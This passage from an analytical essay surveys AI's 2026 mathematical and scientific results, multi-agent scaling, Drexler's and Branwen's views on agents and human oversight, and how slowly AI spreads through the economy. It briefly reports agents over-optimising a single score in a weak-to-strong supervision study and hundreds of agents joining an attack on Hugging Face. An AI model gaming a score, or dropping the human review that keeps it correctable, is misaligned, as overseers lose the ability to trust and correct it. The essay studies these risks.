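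Much of this material, including Stepanov's method and theta functions, already existed, but the proof joined it in a new way. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Fields Medal winner Terence Tao had said that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to have supplied at least the connection. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but he told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the full proof looked "completely different" at first glance.

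Tao was much less impressed by what people had gained. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports a similar complaint from Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it.

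That description was fair when no one could read the file, but it quickly became outdated. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again working with Claude, cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Two other projects have turned it into ordinary mathematical language, at 1,155 and 1,687 pages, though AI did much of that writing and no one has yet independently reviewed all of it. The method was discovered before people understood it, which is awkward for mathematicians, but it is still new.

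### An unfamiliar code and other surprises

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks even less like a rearrangement of old ideas. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) describes the conjecture as a claim about satisfying many constraints at once. An example is colouring the cities on a map when each road has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with a colour at the other. The conjecture implies that it is extremely hard to tell a map on which some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from one on which every colouring breaks nearly all of them.

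Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing out a solution at great length so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Researchers had tried several, including the "long code" and the "short code". The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, says the AI instead used a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, together with a test of how well it stands up to noise. In the same text messages, which her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she calls the paper horribly written and says a more natural proof may exist. Her account is good evidence of originality because she knew what people had already tried and had little reason to exaggerate the AI's achievement.

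Two other results overturned expectations, but the origins of their ideas are documented in less detail. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplifies and strengthens a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed must grow essentially as the square of the list's length, and had argued from this that many other problems were hard too. The new algorithm lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. On a million numbers, that change alone would save about 1% of the work, so its importance is theoretical. A similar result for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

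In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, as the Spanish-language site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported. An operator moves the points of a space around. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator on Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions, also keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. Mathematicians had already built operators that don't, but only in other kinds of space. The model built one in Hilbert space, and the paper is only five pages long.

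These successes are a selection from a larger number of attempts. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems before the company's October release, which contained 722 manuscripts, three of which OpenAI later withdrew. Even if each manuscript had solved a different problem, more than 80% of the problems would have produced no manuscript. But the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of three hours of computing per solution, so OpenAI was not trying its hardest.

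People still contributed essential ideas to some of the year's results. At Microsoft Research, Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang used AI agents to prove the KLS conjecture, which holds that the best flat cut dividing a shape in two is worse than the best cut of any kind by at most a fixed factor, however many dimensions the shape has. According to the Russian article *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026), the agents explored more than 100 approaches and found a promising criterion. The two researchers then saw that they could apply it repeatedly, with each result sharpening the last, and proved that the accumulated errors stayed under control. AI working alone on a similar budget failed, though this is only one comparison on one problem.

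### A borrowed technique and a disputed enzyme

A new result doesn't always need a new method. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of whole-number and fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November article in Quanta Magazine, traces the technique to work that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A computer can check such a record given the curve and its solutions, so the feedback is as clear as in the other cases, but here it led to a better search instead of a new idea.

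A case from biology is more doubtful. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

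The dispute makes this poor evidence that AI can make original discoveries in biology. It also shows how hard it is to judge originality when the same company's model is used both to make discoveries and to advise rivals. Even if the agents found the system by themselves, they found it in data people had already collected. The system's function was still unknown in October, and determining it will probably take laboratory work.

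### AI research with and without a score

For an intelligence explosion, discoveries in AI research matter more than discoveries about primes or enzymes. Anthropic tested its agents on one open problem in AI safety in April 2026. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which may one day be the position of people supervising AI. The experiment had a floor, the performance of the weak supervisor by itself, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model when it learned from correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method closed:

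share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

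The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working ordinary 40-hour weeks would have spent about 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' time, and could not have tried nearly as many methods. More important, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. One likely reason is that agents that spend 800 hours trying to raise a single score will find whatever raises it, including methods that suit only the small models in the experiment. People also chose the problem and designed the scoring. The study is strong evidence that agents can search for research methods, but weaker evidence that the methods they find will be useful.

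In August, researchers at Princeton ran "shadow evaluations" in which agents did open-ended AI research without a fixed score of this kind. Neither of the two resulting papers was accepted. Two papers is a very small sample, and leading machine-learning conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions, so two ordinary human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. An earlier automated system did better on an easier test. Chan and colleagues note that it generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a top conference.

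The contrast between the Anthropic and Princeton experiments fits the idea that agents depend heavily on a clear score, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Checkable answers explain much of the pattern of 2026, because they let developers train models on a huge number of problems without human solutions and let a model discard its failures as it works. But checkable answers don't explain why one search led to a new kind of code and another to a better use of a 20-year-old technique, since a computer could check both.

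They also don't show a model which questions are worth asking. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", The Algorithmic Bridge reported. The proofs since then have weakened the first claim, because a new method can grow into a new branch. They have done little to weaken the second, since people posed all the famous problems. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof will not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case models could solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

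Only part of AI research can be tested quickly, and Anthropic reports that Claude has become extremely good at that part. When asked to speed up code that trains a small model, with fixed checks on the results, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Checking whether a change also helps a frontier model is much slower and more expensive, and the weak-to-strong result failed at this step.

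## Whether tools joined in networks stay bounded

AI research is already done by a network of thousands of people who write training code, design chips and build tests, and none of them improves their own brain. If machines took over those jobs one at a time, progress might accelerate without any single machine doing all of them. People who expect AI to settle into a network of tools often overlook this possibility when they assume that such a network could not run away because no system in it would be improving itself.

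### An explosion made of services

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document. His argument runs as follows:

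1. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. None of them requires competence at everything.
2. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do all of these, because the parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks too.
3. Developers can automate the tasks one by one, and each newly automated task helps them automate the rest.
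4. Once services do nearly all the work, better AI means better research services, which produce better AI. The loop runs through the whole research system, and no component has to rewrite itself.
5. One of the services is the development of new services. The system as a whole can therefore learn to do almost anything, even though each component does only its own job.

Drexler calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. A self-improving agent would need the same research skills in one system, and developers with access to those skills could instead use them to speed up ordinary research. He cites Chollet's essay as an example of the complacency that comes from thinking an explosion requires such an agent.

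The second step is the weak point because it assumes that AI can do every human task. Anyone who thinks machines will never choose good research directions will reject that assumption, and Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But this doubt is about what AI can do, so it applies equally to one large system and to many small ones.

Drexler was partly wrong about the components. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years later, points out that his report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. A company's translator, programmer and research assistant may now be the same model with different instructions. This could tighten the loop, since one improvement to the shared model improves every service. It also weakens Drexler's safeguard of having independent systems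 check one another, because copies of one model tend to miss the same errors.

### Intelligence that grows like a city

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also reject the idea that a single mind will raise itself to godlike intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

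Some of their evidence comes from individual models. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate, in which they use different viewpoints to question and correct one another. Strengthening this habit made the models more accurate. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also strengthens it. This is decent evidence that argument helps reasoning, but one network writing a dialogue is very different from a million agents trying to cooperate.

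The 2025 article, which Evans also co-wrote, with Farrell, Gopnik and Shalizi, treats large models as a medium for human knowledge and denies that scaling them up will produce intelligent agents. The 2026 essay cites the article and keeps the idea that models are compressed human communication, but it adds AI agents to the network as participants. These agents can copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem and combine the results. Most of the minds in this network would not be human. The same social view of intelligence supports a limit in 2025 and rapid growth in 2026, which suggests that it can't settle on its own whether networked tools stay bounded.

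Evans and colleagues write that the explosion "is already here", but they give no growth rate. They mean a change in how minds combine, which could happen even if AI progress stayed steady. They also warn that fear of a single superintelligence leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. This criticism is fair for policies aimed at one machine, but Drexler's network has no such machine and could still improve faster than governments could respond.

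### The slow human step

Both of these networks include people. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people out. He uses "tool AI" for a system that gives people information to act on and "agent AI" for one that takes actions itself.

Part of Branwen's argument is about speed. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one for a person to check the result. Dropping the check saves only 10% of the time. If AI then does the other nine hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, and dropping the check would more than halve that. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves. His example is "advanced chess", played with the help of chess programs. The human players chose most of the moves at first, and later picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes were deciding more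 and more games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out. Suppose a part fails above a certain temperature, which could be any of 1,024 values. An agent that chooses each test after seeing the last result can find the threshold in ten tests, whereas a list of tests fixed in advance would need about a thousand to be sure of finding it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, reached professional level by learning from human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

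Drexler replies that competition affects some decisions much more than others. Traders and armies may have to give machines tactical control, because reaction time matters so much. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less urgency, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before they act. This argument is persuasive for the decision to start a war, but less so for AI research, which involves thousands of small judgements about what to try next, each too minor to justify a delay.

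A better reply is that an agent needn't have open-ended goals. Drexler counts agents as one kind of service, and a coding agent can stop when it has fixed the bug. Branwen points out that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose not to act. That may show that agents are at least as capable as tools, but not that anyone has to give them open-ended goals.

The market has mostly moved toward agents, as Branwen expected. In February 2026 The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* concluded that anyone using a current reasoning model is already working with an agent, because the model makes its own plan and chooses its own tools. These agents usually work on tasks that people set, as Drexler expected, but he also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought people would probably build the unsafe kind unless somebody actively prevented it.

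Limits on individual agents may not hold for a group. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents formed teams and divided up the work without prompting, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*.

### What ten thousand agents add

For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, presented in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) along with a version in Lean. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 agents solved the problem within 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*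 (2026) reports that this cost millions of dollars.

It is not clear how much the number of agents mattered. Noam Brown, who works on such teams at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that the company had not checked because the experiment would be expensive. He attributed less than 10% of the result to the use of many agents and most of it to a very powerful model.

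Ord has estimated how well teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, divide their work. Understanding AI reports that he puts λ, the growth equation's parameter for duplicated effort, between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for human teams. If that range applied to the Navier–Stokes work, 10,000 agents would be 100 to 630 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed one to six years. A team of 1,000 would have taken longer than the team of 10,000, at 12 to 18 days, but used only a third to a half of the computing.

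Other results also show gains that shrink as teams grow:

- In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A team of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.
- *Agensh* (2026) describes agents that had six hours to recreate pandoc, a program for converting documents. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%.
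- Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on some tasks even when the single agents had plenty of time. Only a team managed to finish one of the tasks.

The Berkeley result is the best sign that teams can add ability as well as speed, though it covers only a few tasks.

### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

How much a team of agents helps depends largely on whether someone can divide the problem. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. When they moved on to the core of the Linux operating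 system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini himself found a way to divide the work. He had an existing compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

Even a job that divides neatly may not be worth dividing. Suppose it has three parts that would each take an agent 20 minutes. One agent would need an hour, while three working at once could finish in 20 minutes. But if each of the three first spends 15 minutes learning the background, and fixing conflicts between their results takes another 30, the job takes 65 minutes. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes software that estimates this extra time and splits a job only when doing so should be faster overall.

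Large groups of agents can also lose time to administration. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* reports on a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

However, managing agents well need not cost much. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the coordinating agent accounts for only about 1% to 2% of the cost of running the models. That leaves nearly all the computing for the worker agents, though they may still search for the same things.

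Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 agents' estimates is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

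There is little direct evidence about AI research. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four parallel agents with one on four tasks. The extra agents helped on three tasks but not on the one that involved improving the training of a small language model. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that agents did better when they shared their results and took specialised roles. The programs they wrote for AI chips took 2% to 28% less time to run than those written by agents working independently.

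### What this does to an explosion

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that such results undermine forecasts of an explosion. He notes that Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the experiments each tenfold increase in agents often brings the same small gain as the last, or a smaller one. If AI research as a whole worked this way, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself.

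Ord's range is less damaging. A lower λ doesn't necessarily mean lower returns to research effort, r, because researchers estimate r as a whole. With r still at 1.39 and λ at 0.6, the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate would take about three years instead of 17 months. It would also need about 20 doublings of efficiency instead of 8.5, so efficiency would be much more likely to hit a ceiling first. But a team working on one problem for a few hours may be a poor guide to a whole field, where researchers can spread out over many problems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) seems right to call it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect.

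Trammell thinks the answer depends on how quickly the methods for dividing and recombining research improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same AI research problem and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time.

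These limits on speed would also apply to a single superintelligent machine, which would have to divide its work among chips, avoid repeating itself and wait for experiments to finish. Drexler accepts the structural claims that AI will consist of many parts, that each part will have a limited task and that knowledge will pass through institutions, but he still expects that progress could become explosively fast.

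Human approval is the exception, because a network can't move faster than the people who must approve its every step. Drexler thinks people could keep control without slowing research down, because a better training algorithm has no direct effect on the outside world. They could monitor that work from outside the loop and reserve careful checks for finished products. But human review can keep progress gradual only if it is inside the loop, where, by Branwen's argument, companies have the strongest reason to remove it.

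## How fast AI spreads into work and institutions

An AI company can decide in an afternoon to stop reviewing some of the code its agents write, while a hospital would have to persuade doctors, insurers, regulators and its own lawyers before it stopped checking an AI system's diagnoses. Most of the economy is more like the hospital, so AI could improve quickly for years before it changed most people's work.

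Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor base their theory of AI on this difference. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive about as gradually as those of earlier inventions. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

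### Four stages at four speeds

The theory divides technological change into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out clearly:

1. Invention: researchers find new methods, such as a better way to train language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Adoption: people, teams and firms choose to use the products.
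4. Diffusion: organisations, laws and habits change so that people can make good use of them.

Mistakes do little harm while a technology is being invented, but often do more once people use it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its losses harmed no one. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data for the next version. This took more than two decades because they could put more cars on more difficult roads only when it was safe enough.

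Reliability matters as much as average skill. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100, a firm can hand those over without checking the results, but if it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

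Organisations also depend on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. For example, an experienced insurance clerk may know which garages inflate their bills. A model can't learn that from the internet, and an insurer that teaches it to a model may not want to share the result with competitors. Many firms would therefore have to do the same work separately.

### Forty years of electric factories

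Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electricity barely raised the productivity of American factories for nearly 40 years. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had not made offices more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same explanation to AI, as does Buteau in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

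A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole system turned even when only one machine was in use. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

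The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a working one. They also had to learn by experiment how to run a production line, and to hire and train workers for jobs with more autonomy. Electric motors were supplying about half of factory power by around 1919, and manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s. David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the motors.

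Steam was slower still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the economic gains came only after 1830. One reason was that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

These cases are good evidence that a very useful invention can take decades to raise productivity, but we can't use them to predict how long AI will take. A firm can start using AI without putting up a building, but it may have to change who is responsible for decisions, which can be just as hard.

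### A delay is not a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and they say their argument would hold even if research on AI methods sped up without limit. Many readers discovered their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), because a single product release is poor evidence about the direction of AI.

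They make a separate claim about capability, that some tasks have limits no intelligence can overcome. Nobody will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow too quickly. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions concern particular tasks, and the argument doesn't carry over to writing faster training code, where better methods do improve results.

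Slow adoption could still hold back AI capabilities indirectly. Some systems need data that only real use can provide, as self-driving cars did. AI companies also buy chips with money from customers, or from investors who expect customers, so they would have to buy fewer if the customers took too long to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is therefore a weak argument for a plateau. The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that the thesis may even allow a gradual rise, over a few decades, to systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and "normal" would be an odd word for that. *AI is not normal technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, however long it takes.

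The latest version of the thesis is narrower than the original. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a fast takeoff, though they allowed that recursive self-improvement might be possible. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, which he said companies could achieve in the lab. He thinks it could soon make models much faster and more efficient, because a computer can measure speed and efficiency, but he doubts it would make them creative.

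This is a large concession, because most models of a software intelligence explosion are about improvements in efficiency. Narayanan's doubts about creativity are also partly out of date. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to finding surprising connections between unrelated fields, but four months later the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to have contained such a connection.

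His argument about what would happen outside the lab is stronger. He argues that today's models have enormous economic potential and that firms will take a couple of decades to realise it, whether or not the models improve. Favaro and Clark imagine a similar future, in which AI stops improving but continues to spread. On this view, no discovery in a lab could suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles are in hospitals, courts and offices.

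### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Factories had to wait for power stations, cables and new buildings before they could run on electricity, but much of what AI needs already exists. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, and most office work had long been done on computers.

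Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from using it well. Everyone can get a new model the day it is released, but people still have to change their routines and learn when to distrust it. This is true, but the time people need to adapt explains a delay of years more easily than one of decades.

AI may also make its own adoption easier. For instance, an agent can write the software that connects a model to a firm's old databases. Tacit knowledge might also become easier to collect. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) suggests that developers could pay people for recordings of their work and train the next model on them. This should work well for anything people do on a screen every day, but less well for knowledge they need once in ten years, such as what to do when the largest customer goes bankrupt. Some people will also refuse to train their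 replacements.

New companies could avoid some of the reorganisation. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk suggested that a company designed around AI might let it exercise judgement that an older company would reserve for people. The history of electrification partly supports this, since industries that were building new factories anyway were among the first to adopt electric power. But a new firm needs time to win customers from old ones, and a new bank still needs a licence.

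For an intelligence explosion, the most important users are AI companies. They get each model first, they employ people who know how to use it, and they need little outside permission to let it write code. Anthropic says its staff wrote code much like staff at any other technology company until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 had agents that could write and edit entire files. Anthropic reorganised its main kind of work in roughly three years, whereas American factories took about 20 years to go from 5% electric power to 50%.

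*Lab vs. Life* contrasts the normal-technology thesis with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. The two differ partly on whether AI needs constant experience of the outside world to improve. If it does, slow adoption will slow AI progress as well as its effects, but if experiments in a data centre are enough, slow adoption won't prevent rapid early progress.

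### What people and firms have done so far

Adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as use. In August 2024, a survey found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but they cost far more than a free chatbot. Most people in the survey used AI only occasionally, so it assisted with somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Businesses adopted AI more slowly. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms reporting that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025.

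Both figures predate the much better agents of 2026. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) argued in November that people were still taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But that was a talk to historians and can't replace a new survey.

The work that AI can do has changed much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at about 21%.

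Gains like these may not affect customers for a while, then affect them a lot. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, an AI attempt costs $5, and the client spends $30 worth of time checking it. If the attempt fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Saving compared with hiring the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $230 | None; it costs $30 more |
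| 21% | $193 | $7 |
| 41.3% | $152 | $48 |

In this invented example, trying AI first becomes worthwhile when its success rate reaches 17.5%. A client who looked only at adoption would see no change until then, even though the agents' success rate had risen sevenfold.

The index also tests agents on projects that a client has already defined. Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code is only about a third of a software engineer's work. Another third is deciding what to build, and the rest is delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility. If AI did all the coding instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could do one and a half times as much work. Narayanan thinks the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved. Mounk asks whether AI will soon do those parts too, but there isn't enough evidence yet to tell.

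Price is becoming less of an obstacle to adoption. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents.

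When people have to check the work, cheaper AI matters less than one might expect from these numbers. In the freelance example, free AI would save the client only another $5. Cheaper AI matters most for work that a computer can check, such as much of AI research.

### Missing jobs and missing productivity

American employers have 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than they would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The report points to AI as a possible cause.

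AI is unlikely to explain the beginning of that decline. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few firms could have replaced anyone with it. Many firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, which Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics considers the likely reason for the earlier job cuts in information technology (Fortune, 2026).

In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of AI's effect on employment. It found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap it associates with AI had widened to 19% for young workers. This is consistent with firms keeping their staff but no longer hiring beginners. A general slump is a less plausible explanation for this gap than for the white-collar total, but something else could have hurt the jobs most exposed to AI at the same time.

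Two articles published a day apart in February 2026 reported opposite readings of the productivity statistics. On 14 February, *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026) reported the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI was not yet visible in national figures. Slok mentioned the "J-curve", the theory that firms spend time and money reorganising before they see any benefit, and added, "Maybe not." The next day's Fortune article quoted Brown, who had noticed that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 although employment there fell, and concluded that AI was already making a large contribution to productivity growth. Both could be right, since Brown was describing one of the first industries to adopt AI and Slok was describing the whole economy.

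### Why fast AI progress need not make the economy explode

Some inventions raise growth only while they spread. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb, which left people permanently better off but stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. If AI raised output by 20% over ten years and then had no further effect, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research. They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, so its effects on growth could last much longer.

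Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why even a long-lasting effect could be slow. Jones is the economist whose growth equation underlies most models of the software loop. Here he and Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, their formula becomes:

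output = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. If both are 10, output is 5. If machines raise Y₁ to 100, output rises to about 9.1, and even an infinite Y₁ would raise it only to 10. Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". By the same formula, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% in an economy where software accounts for 2% of income.

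But an AI that could do most office work would replace much more work than today's software does. If the tasks it took over accounted for half of all income, an unlimited supply of them would double output, or quadruple it if the people who used to do them moved to the remaining tasks. Spread over 20 years, these gains would add 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is enormous by historical standards but still finite.

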